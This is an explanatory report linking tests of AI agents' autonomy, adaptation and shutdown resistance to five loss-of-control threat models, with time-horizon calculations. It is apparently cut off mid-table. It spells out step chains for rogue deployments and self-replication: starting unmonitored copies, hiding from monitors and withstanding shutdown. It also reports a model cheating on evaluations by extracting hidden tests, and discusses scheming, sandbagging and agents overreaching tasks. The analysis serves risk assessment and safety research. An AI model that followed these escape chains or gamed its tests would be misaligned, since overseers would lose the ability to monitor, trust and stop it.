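# Which tests of AI agents' autonomy and shutdown resistance bear on which threat models

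## Agents, evaluations and threat models: the basic notions

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it use tools to take many actions in a row. If someone asks for a train to Leeds, a chatbot writes out some advice, while an agent opens the railway's website, compares departures, fills in the booking form and puts the journey in the calendar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to act as the important difference from earlier generative AI. The ability to act also makes mistakes harder to undo. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but can't stop an email that an agent has already sent.

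Companies, government institutes and non-profit organisations test agents for properties that bear on human control: how long an agent can work alone, how it copes with new situations, whether it could copy itself to other computers, whether it can do AI research, and whether it stops when told to. Interest in these properties comes from scenarios of severe harm, up to a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system's harmful actions. A test score alone does not measure that risk. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that many evaluations report performance numbers without linking them to loss of control.

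### Agents and tests

The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. For the train journey, it consists of the web browser, a file with the traveller's railcard number, and a standing instruction to ask before paying. A better scaffold makes the same model a more capable agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public collection of software engineering problems, by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, but a test still measures the model and scaffold together.

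SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that people can compare systems. Similarly, in a national school exam, every pupil answers the same paper and every marker uses the same key.

The two main kinds of agent test are capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when it tries, and propensity evaluations, which test what it tends to do when it has a choice. A driving test is a capability evaluation of a learner. A recorder that an insurer puts in a customer's car is closer to a propensity evaluation, because it shows how the customer usually drives without an examiner present. *PropensityBench* (2025) is a propensity evaluation for language models. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and what it calls self-proliferation, for which it lists seven capabilities ranging from self-understanding to survival and the preservation of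 a legacy.

A threat model for an AI system describes, step by step, how the system could lead to a specified harm, including the actor and the pathway. A householder who worries that a burglar will climb through the unlocked kitchen window and take the jewellery also has a threat model, and she knows from it which window to lock. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a threat model from a threat actor, a harm vector and a target. In its example, a technical non-expert (the actor) uses AI help to discover and exploit software vulnerabilities (the vector) in critical national infrastructure (the target).

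Evaluations for dangerous capabilities took shape around 2023, when the usual tests looked for problems such as bias, toxicity and untruthfulness. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, proposed adding tests for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It separated dangerous-capability evaluations from what it called alignment evaluations, which look for a propensity to cause harm. Its nine dangerous capabilities included cyber-offence, long-horizon planning, AI development and self-proliferation. It listed resistance to being shut down among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for. Mary Phuong, who co-wrote that paper, and other colleagues published actual evaluations in 2024. Part of their method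 was to break tasks on which models scored zero into smaller steps and estimate from those how far off success was.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines agents inside AI companies in terms of means, motive and opportunity, as detectives do with suspects. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take. Motive concerns whether they might attempt such actions, and opportunity concerns whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards around the agents.

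An agent causes harm only if it is able to, is inclined to and is not prevented from doing so. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates this with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk, if the robber does not steal, or if the robber is in jail. Each of these reasons corresponds to a type of argument that a developer could use in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a given setting.

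| | For an agent | Test that informs it | Argument that denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | It could carry out the harmful action | Capability evaluation | Inability |
| Motive | It would attempt the action | Propensity evaluation, and records of behaviour in real use | Trustworthiness |
| Opportunity | The attempt would get past the safeguards | Control evaluation, in which testers play the attacker against the real safeguards | Control |

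An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe in some respect because it cannot perform a step that a particular harm requires. Goemans and colleagues phrase the claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards" and consider this type of argument the simplest and best understood of those available.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write a similar scheme as a product of probabilities. Scheming is their word for an AI system that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. With the upright bar read as "given that":

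P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. With invented values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is 0.009, just under one per cent, even though the system is almost certainly able to scheme. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning and warn that actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated. The factors also don't exactly match the detective's three words, because the first, the ability to scheme, is only part of the means, and the last combines the ability to do damage with the strength of the safeguards.

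Unlike the other two factors, opportunity is not a property of the agent. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which also draws on criminology, uses misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, the last of which is something the model does. But whether evasion works depends on the monitor. An agent that evades a weak monitor in a laboratory test may be unable to evade the one a company actually uses, or the reverse, so a test of opportunity is informative about one set of safeguards at one time.

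The motive can come from an agent's users rather than from the agent itself. When criminals use an agent, the relevant propensity is how readily it complies with their requests.

### Five threat models

Three properties recur in the scenarios that worry researchers most. Autonomy here means working for long stretches without human help. Adaptation means successfully changing one's methods when the situation is new or an opponent responds. Refusal to stop includes shutdown resistance, which means acting to prevent, delay or undo a shutdown that an authorised person has ordered. Italics after a step show which of these properties it needs.

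**A rogue deployment inside an AI company.** METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from an AI safety research organisation, uses the term for any deployment from which the safety measures are absent, so it also counts employees or hackers who run a model unmonitored. The essay divides the catastrophe into two stages: the rogue deployment starts while the safety measures are still in place, and then it does the damage. For an agent acting on its own account, the chain runs:

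1. The company gives an agent computing power and access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that it can do AI development.
2. The agent starts copies that no monitor watches. *Autonomy.*
3. It hides them from staff and from monitoring software. *Adaptation.*
4. The copies secure more computing power or a longer run. *Autonomy, adaptation.*
5. If the company finds them, they withstand its attempt to shut them down. *Adaptation, refusal to stop.*
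6. They do the long work that a catastrophe takes, such as amassing wealth or building weapons. *Autonomy, adaptation.*

Redwood Research argues that the sixth step, causing a catastrophe, is hard because it takes many actions and the safeguards could catch the agent at any of them. It considers the second step, starting an unmonitored copy, easy because this might take twenty lines of simple code. Even with ten processors for an hour, the copy could take thousands of unmonitored actions to find a way to keep running for longer. However, the company knows where its data centre is and can switch off the whole building. The third and fifth steps can partly substitute for each other, since copies that nobody finds don't have to resist a shutdown. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

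**Autonomous replication outside a company** means that an agent obtains computers, copies itself onto them and keeps the copies running without human help. The UK AI Security Institute tests four parts of this: obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. A threat model also needs a step in which the copies cause harm, because their existence alone harms few people.

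1. The weights arrive somewhere beyond the developer's control. *Autonomy, if the agent itself takes them.*
2. The agent gets money and rents or seizes computers. *Autonomy.*
3. It installs the model and starts the copies. *Autonomy.*
4. The copies keep running when a provider closes an account or the authorities intervene. *Adaptation, refusal to stop.*
5. They gather enough resources to do harm on a large scale. *Autonomy, adaptation.*

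Shevlane and colleagues suggest that an agent could earn the money through crowdwork or ransomware. The first step is already complete for an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, so securing the most advanced weights delays this scenario more than it prevents it.

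**AI research that outruns oversight.** Here nobody has to escape from anything.

1. An AI company hands a growing share of its research to agents. *Autonomy.*
2. The agents design and run experiments whose results shape the next model, and the cycle speeds up. *Autonomy, adaptation.*
3. Human reviewers fall behind, and the company uses AI systems to check the work of AI systems.
4. A flaw enters the next model or its safety tests, by accident or by sabotage.
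5. That model takes over research and checking in its turn, and the staff no longer understand enough to find the flaw or reverse it.

The third step has begun. According to the Singapore agenda, frontier developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. Uuk and colleagues take from the *International AI Safety Report* a distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions, out of competitive pressure or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. The research scenario can take either form. Balesni and colleagues describe active versions, in which a scheming system poisons its successor's training data or misrepresents safety findings. The passive version can occur even if the system has no bad motive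 and would stop when told to, because the people in charge never tell it to stop.

**Cyberattacks by people who use autonomous agents.**

1. Someone who wants to attack a target obtains a capable agent and gets round its refusals, or picks a model that has none.
2. The agent surveys the target and finds a vulnerability. *Autonomy.*
3. It writes a working exploit, the code that makes use of the vulnerability. *Autonomy.*
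4. It moves through the victim's network while the defenders respond. *Autonomy, adaptation.*
5. It copies out data or disables systems.

The second and third steps correspond to the requirement in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that a model get from vulnerability analysis to a functional exploit on its own. Attackers need this autonomy only if they could not do the work themselves or want to hit more targets than they could handle manually. A skilled crew can use an agent for one step and do the others manually. Shutdown resistance is almost irrelevant to this chain, because the agent does what its operator wants. The propensity that matters is compliance with harmful requests. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 48 to 55% of the harmful agent tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark with no attempt to trick it, and 73% with a standard trick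 prompt.

**Overreach during ordinary work.** An agent overreaches when it knowingly goes beyond the scope or boundaries the user set. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives as examples breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), bypassing safeguards, using an exploit to reach the internet, and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have.

1. A user gives an agent an ordinary task and access to real systems.
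2. The agent meets an obstacle, such as a permission it lacks.
3. It finds a way round and takes it, knowing that the user did not allow this. *Adaptation.*
4. Nobody notices in time, or the agent carries on after an order to stop. *In the second case, refusal to stop.*
5. The action destroys data, exposes secrets or damages someone else's systems.

This chain requires the least of an agent, usually ends in the smallest harm, and has the most evidence from practice. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. It knew of no egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The chain covers only what an agent does knowingly, which excludes a failure that Li and colleagues describe. When an agent's memory fills up, the scaffold summarises earlier instructions and can silently drop one like "confirm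 before acting". Such agents have gone on to take destructive actions and ignore attempts to stop them. The damage may be the same, but the fault lies in the memory system, so a test of the agent's motives would miss it.

### Four questions that link a test to a threat model

With the chains written out, one can put four link questions to any test:

1. Which step of which threat model does the test measure?
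2. Is that step necessary for the harm?
3. What does a low score show?
4. What does a high score show?

Results from different safety benchmarks are hard to interpret without a threat model, and so is the claim that one model is "safer" than another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The sample is small, but the benchmarks covered matters as different as harmful requests, instructions hidden in web pages and misaligned goals, and there is no reason why a model that does well at one step of one chain should do well at another.

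The third and fourth questions have lopsided answers. A step is necessary if the harm cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the harm follows once the step has happened. Flour is necessary for bread and nowhere near sufficient. The steps of a threat model are mostly like flour. For a chain in which every step must happen,

P(harm by this route) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … ≤ P(least likely step)

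Failure at a necessary step can rule out a scenario, but success at that step is not enough to establish it. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting through one necessary step, its chance of completing the whole chain of steps is at most 1%, however good it is at the rest. If a test shows a 90% chance at one step and nobody has measured the others, the chance of completing the chain could be anywhere from zero to 90%.

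Inability arguments rest on the first half of that sentence. *Safety Cases* describes how they are usually constructed. An evaluator starts from an unacceptable outcome, such as AI systems acquiring destructive power by themselves, and lists strategies that lead there, such as surviving and replicating on the internet until they have accumulated a lot of money. The evaluator then designs a safe proxy task, so that an agent that fails the task could not carry out the strategy. The paper's example is using a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, since an agent that cannot open an account could not earn money there.

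A proxy task meant to show that a system lacks a dangerous capability must be no harder than the real strategy, or failing it would prove nothing. Goemans and colleagues likewise start from the least sophisticated attacks that could do harm, because they reason that a system incapable of those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Passing an easy proxy, however, is only weak evidence of danger. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends testing a range of difficulties and tracking the margin of safety, which is the distance between the hardest task the system can do and the dangerous one.

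A low score supports an inability argument only under conditions that are hard to meet. Balesni and colleagues name four. The map of capabilities must include every capability that could lead to the harm. The tests must cover the whole map, or performance on them must predict performance on the capabilities they leave out. The tasks must be realistic enough to predict behaviour in use. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, must get close to what the model can actually do, which also requires that the model not be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). *Safety Cases* adds that the inability must last as long as the system is in use, even as users build new scaffolds around it and perhaps retrain it.

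The second link question is easy to misjudge because a step can be necessary for the harm without the agent having to perform it. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, a hired crowdworker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing capability. For example, an agent's inability to pass an identity check does not block a plan in which a human accomplice passes it.

A developer can show that a system has an ability by letting it perform the task, but the ability alone does not establish the threat scenario. Showing that the system lacks the ability would rule the scenario out, but critics can always object that the testers could have tried harder to elicit it. Propensity evaluations have a similar problem. If an agent resists shutdown once, that shows it can happen in that setting, but a hundred compliant runs do not show what the agent would do in settings that nobody tried.

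Inability arguments also stop working once systems become capable enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on them and developers to need other arguments once systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. In March 2024, *Safety Cases* said that current systems seemed "utterly incapable" of achieving unacceptable outcomes in any plausible environment. Two years later, METR found small rogue deployments plausible. Once such deployments are plausible, an argument for safety has to rely on motive and opportunity, where tests are less mature.

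### An example: the agent that must rent a server

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark for self-replication, includes tasks such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. A simple test of this type might give the agent a browser, a means of payment and the instruction to rent a server. The agent passes if the server is running at the end.

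The test measures part of the second step of autonomous replication, obtaining computers. It has little to do with a rogue deployment inside a company, where computers are already available, and nothing to do with overreach if the instruction permits the purchase. Attackers might want their agent to rent machines for a cyberattack, but they can rent them themselves in a few minutes.

To replicate, an agent must obtain computers, which it could do by renting them, breaking into machines or persuading somebody to lend it some. A low score on renting therefore rules out only one way to complete the second step, and only if the testers tried properly to get the agent to succeed. The agent may have failed because the provider's website blocks automated browsers, or because the scaffold could not read the text message with the confirmation code, and nobody should count on either obstacle to stop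 it in future. To rule out the second step entirely, testers would need low scores on all the plausible ways to obtain a computer.

A high score shows that the agent can rent a server when given the instruction and the money. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its tasks are simpler than their real counterparts and that real replication would require several such actions in sequence without detection. In its 2025 results, the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to replicate onto the machines and keep their access. A high score is not evidence about motive, because the agent was following an instruction. Renting servers is also routine work that customers will expect a good software agent to manage. But a high score does weaken the inability argument. A developer who claims that its agents could not replicate can no longer cite this step and has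 to find a later or harder one at which they still fail.

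## General autonomy: how long a task an agent can finish alone

Autonomy can mean either the ability to finish a long task without help or permission to act without someone checking each step. A trainee surgeon may be able to take out an appendix months before her hospital lets her operate alone, and a short-staffed hospital may let her do so too soon. Companies also have to decide when to let agents work unchecked. When a new model set an autonomy record in May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that the record alone would not persuade American firms to hand over control.

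The five threat models differ in who gives the agent permission to act alone. In the research scenario, an AI company gives it gradually. An attacker who points an agent at a hospital's network gives it freely, and in a rogue deployment nobody gives it. An organisation's access rules show what an agent is permitted to do. Tests of autonomy measure how long a task an agent can finish alone, a capability that all five threat models need to some degree.

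The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, although the name leads many readers to think it measures how long an agent can run. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains this distinction and reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repetition doesn't make a task longer, so an agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times.

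### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, the agent must work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. A program marks every task.

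Next, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. The calculation excludes many failed attempts, since people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

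The agent then tries each task several times, and METR counts each try as a success or a failure. Finally, a logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues write the formula with a plain "log". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, uses base 2, which is easier to work with because it counts in doublings. The choice of base changes only the scale of β.

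### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR takes both numbers from the same fitted curve, so together they determine its slope.

1. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, which is 3.42 doublings.
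2. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386.
3. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a β of 0.405, or about 0.41.
4. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes. Multiplying by β gives 0.92, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.92)) is 0.71.

The agent therefore has about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task. The same steps give a horizon for any success rate. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 4.595, or 11.3 doublings of task length. Halving the agent's 50% horizon of 289 minutes that many times gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds.

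The seven seconds are an extrapolation and should not be taken as a measurement. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could swing the result. The shape of the curve matters too. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that success decays like a radioactive substance, halving with each further stretch of task length. With a half-life of 289 minutes, the numbers come out very differently away from the middle:

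| Success rate | Longest task, logistic curve | Longest task, half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 206 hours | 16 hours |
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

There are also reasons to doubt the slope. For the models Kwa and colleagues tested, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was almost eleven times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian found that one slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures than METR's separate slopes did. They also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems. A small gain in skill can therefore move an 80% horizon of 27 minutes a long way, and going from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

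### Values, doubling times and the ceiling

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's values on the new suite and the later value for Claude Opus 4.6 from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
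| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

New tasks alone can shift a model's time horizon substantially. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a later version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR then found a mistake in the penalty its fitting procedure uses to keep the curve's parameters from taking extreme values, and corrected it on 3 March 2026. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The January values in the table predate it.

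The trend is steadier than any single value, because a suite with too many easy tasks raises every model's score together. But the measured speed of the trend depends on the starting year. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow almost fourfold at the slowest of these rates and seventeenfold at the fastest.

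By the spring of 2026 the suite was nearly too easy for the best models. To measure a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could show its limit, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on its results page that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The 16 hours that commentators quoted for that model therefore show little more than that it had reached the limit of what the suite can measure.

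METR has since changed what it tests. For its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) relied on five tasks, including a competition to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of exercises in conceptual argument. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities have kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

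### One model, three time horizons

Making tasks harder doesn't solve the problem of models cheating on them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

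The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. Under the most generous rule, its time horizon would already be far beyond a working month (167 hours), a level Kwa and colleagues had projected for about mid-2029. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

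When an agent cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure ignores the chance that it could have done the task properly, while counting it as a success credits it with a skill it hasn't shown, and the same cheat may not be available on the next task. Scoring such runs both ways gives lower and upper limits on what the agent might have achieved honestly. Relying on the lower limit is dangerous when arguing that an agent lacks an ability, because the agent may have been able to complete those tasks without cheating.

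The cheating is also evidence about propensity, and bears directly on overreach during ordinary work. However, METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

METR instead had to base its conclusion about risk on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. These suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, so METR did not expect it to enable fully automated AI research.

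### Tidy tasks and real work

Tasks that a program can mark tend to be tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers of METR's own code to fix the same issues, and that the agents' results matched the contractors' times. The hours in a time horizon are therefore those a skilled newcomer to the project would need, and someone who knows the code well would need far fewer.

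AI companies have begun to publish comparable figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with each group placed at the geometric mean of its range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points, but it is well below the values on METR's suite.

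Using such data, the technology writer Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. If company researchers judge a task's length by how quickly an insider would do it, METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers accounts for a factor of 5 to 18. For OpenAI, that leaves a factor of about two to seven. Naam is probably right that the benchmark overstates what agents manage in messy work, though by less than his headline numbers. His comparison also uses a projection from another capability index. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours,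 for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, which the difference in measurement could explain.

How much the gap matters depends on the threat model. Much of the work in a cyberattack resembles METR's tasks, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A long horizon on tidy tasks is weaker evidence that an agent could run a research programme or build up a business to fund more computers, because these require judgement and dealing with other people.

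### Retries and single failures

The choice of a 50% success rate draws the most criticism. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar that does not address reliable performance. He is right about an agent that has to work unsupervised in a bank or a hospital. But METR's professionals failed almost half of their own attempts at the longer tasks, which makes the low bar look less odd. And in some of the threat models, an agent could succeed less than half the time and still be dangerous.

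An attacker who looks for a vulnerability in a copy of the victim's software, on his own machine, can try as often as he can afford. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time, an attacker who can retry has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, and more than 99% in fifty. For this attacker, the 10% horizon (the length of task the agent completes 10% of the time) is more informative than the 50% horizon, and much longer.

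The formula overstates the attacker's chance of success, because tries at the same task are not independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If tries were independent with a 50% chance of success, ten of them would almost guarantee success on any of these tasks. On METR's figures, retrying helps only with the mixed third, which raises the share of tasks solved to about two thirds. The true share may be somewhat higher, since METR now runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 5% chance of success per try would fail all six about three times in four. The attacker also has to recognise which tries succeeded, which is easy for an exploit that gains access but hard for a forecast or a research plan.

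When an agent tries to start a rogue deployment inside a company, a single failure can end the attempt by alerting people who can switch the agent off. If the plan takes 20 actions and each has a 1% chance of exposing the agent, it stays hidden with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. At 5% per action, the probability falls to 36%. Each action may be short and technically simple, so near-perfect reliability on tasks of a few minutes matters more here than a 50% chance of completing a two-day task.

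METR's suite gives little help in estimating a 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. That would be the wrong measure anyway, because failing a task is different from getting caught. A program that crashes on a private machine attracts no attention, while a successful action may leave a trace in a log. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the benchmark, quotes a point from METR's own list of shortcomings, that very few of the tasks punish a single mistake. An agent can usually notice its mistake and start again, but if it were being watched, that mistake could get it caught.

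### The link to the five threat models

The time horizon bears on every step that takes long, unaided technical work. All five threat models include such steps, but they differ in how reliably the agent must complete them.

| Threat model | Where a long horizon helps | Reliability the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment inside an AI company | Securing more computing power, then the long work that does the damage | Very high while monitors can catch it, lower afterwards |
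| Autonomous replication outside a company | Getting money and computers, installing the model | Low if lost accounts cost little, since other copies can try again |
| AI research that outruns oversight | Designing and running experiments | Moderate if checking results is cheap, high if it isn't |
| Cyberattacks by people who use agents | Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits | Low in preparation, higher inside a watched network |
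| Overreach during ordinary work | Getting round an obstacle that would stop a weaker agent | Very low, because agents do so many tasks |

The last row follows from the number of tasks agents carry out. If they carry out a million tasks and one in ten thousand ends in a harmful overreach, there are a hundred harmful cases. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks would not reliably reveal such a low rate.

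Threat models also differ in whether they require a long horizon. Overreach can happen within a ten-minute job, and Redwood Research considered it easy to start an unmonitored copy. People can also split a long task into short ones and guide the agent from one to the next. Agents in a lasting rogue deployment, or replicating outside a company, have to act without such help, so they need to be capable of long, coherent work. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR considered capability a more important limit than alignment on the catastrophic loss-of-control risk from current models.

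A low horizon can support an inability argument against several scenarios at once, unlike a test of a single step, such as renting a server. METR made such an argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, judging it a low-risk incremental improvement with regard to both the automation of AI research and rogue replication. The argument needs a wide margin, because changing only the testing software moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164, and abilities in other fields can be far above or below those in software. The margin also shrinks quickly, because at a doubling time of 89 days the horizon quadruples in six months. The threat models don't specify how many hours would be too many. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, which is a reasonable marker for economic value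 but an arbitrary one for danger.

A long horizon weakens every inability argument based on the agent losing track of long tasks, but it doesn't show that the agent could carry out any of the five scenarios. None of the tasks in the original suite involved other autonomous agents, so the results don't show how well an agent copes with defenders who respond. Cyber ranges test that more directly. The horizon also doesn't measure whether the agent would attempt any of the scenarios. Companies want long horizons because the agent can do more work before anyone has to step in, and the threat models depend on them for the same reason.

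## Adaptation: coping with new situations and with opponents

Adaptation covers learning how an unfamiliar environment works, recovering from setbacks, and dealing with opponents who react to the agent's moves. A sales representative on her first trip to a foreign city needs all three abilities if she has to work out the tram system, get back on schedule after missing a connection, and keep a customer who has just had a better offer from a competitor. Researchers test AI agents for all three, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

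The five threat models need these abilities to different degrees:

| Threat model | Working out an unfamiliar environment | Recovering from errors over a long run | Responding to countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment inside an AI company | Little, since the agent already works on the company's systems | For the long work that does the damage | To stay hidden and to withstand a shutdown |
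| Autonomous replication outside a company | For each new provider's systems | To keep copies running for months | Once providers close accounts |
| AI research that outruns oversight | For experiments with unknown results | For long projects | Only if the agent sabotages work that people check |
| Cyberattacks by people who use agents | For the victim's network | Less, since the attacker can step in | Once the defenders notice |
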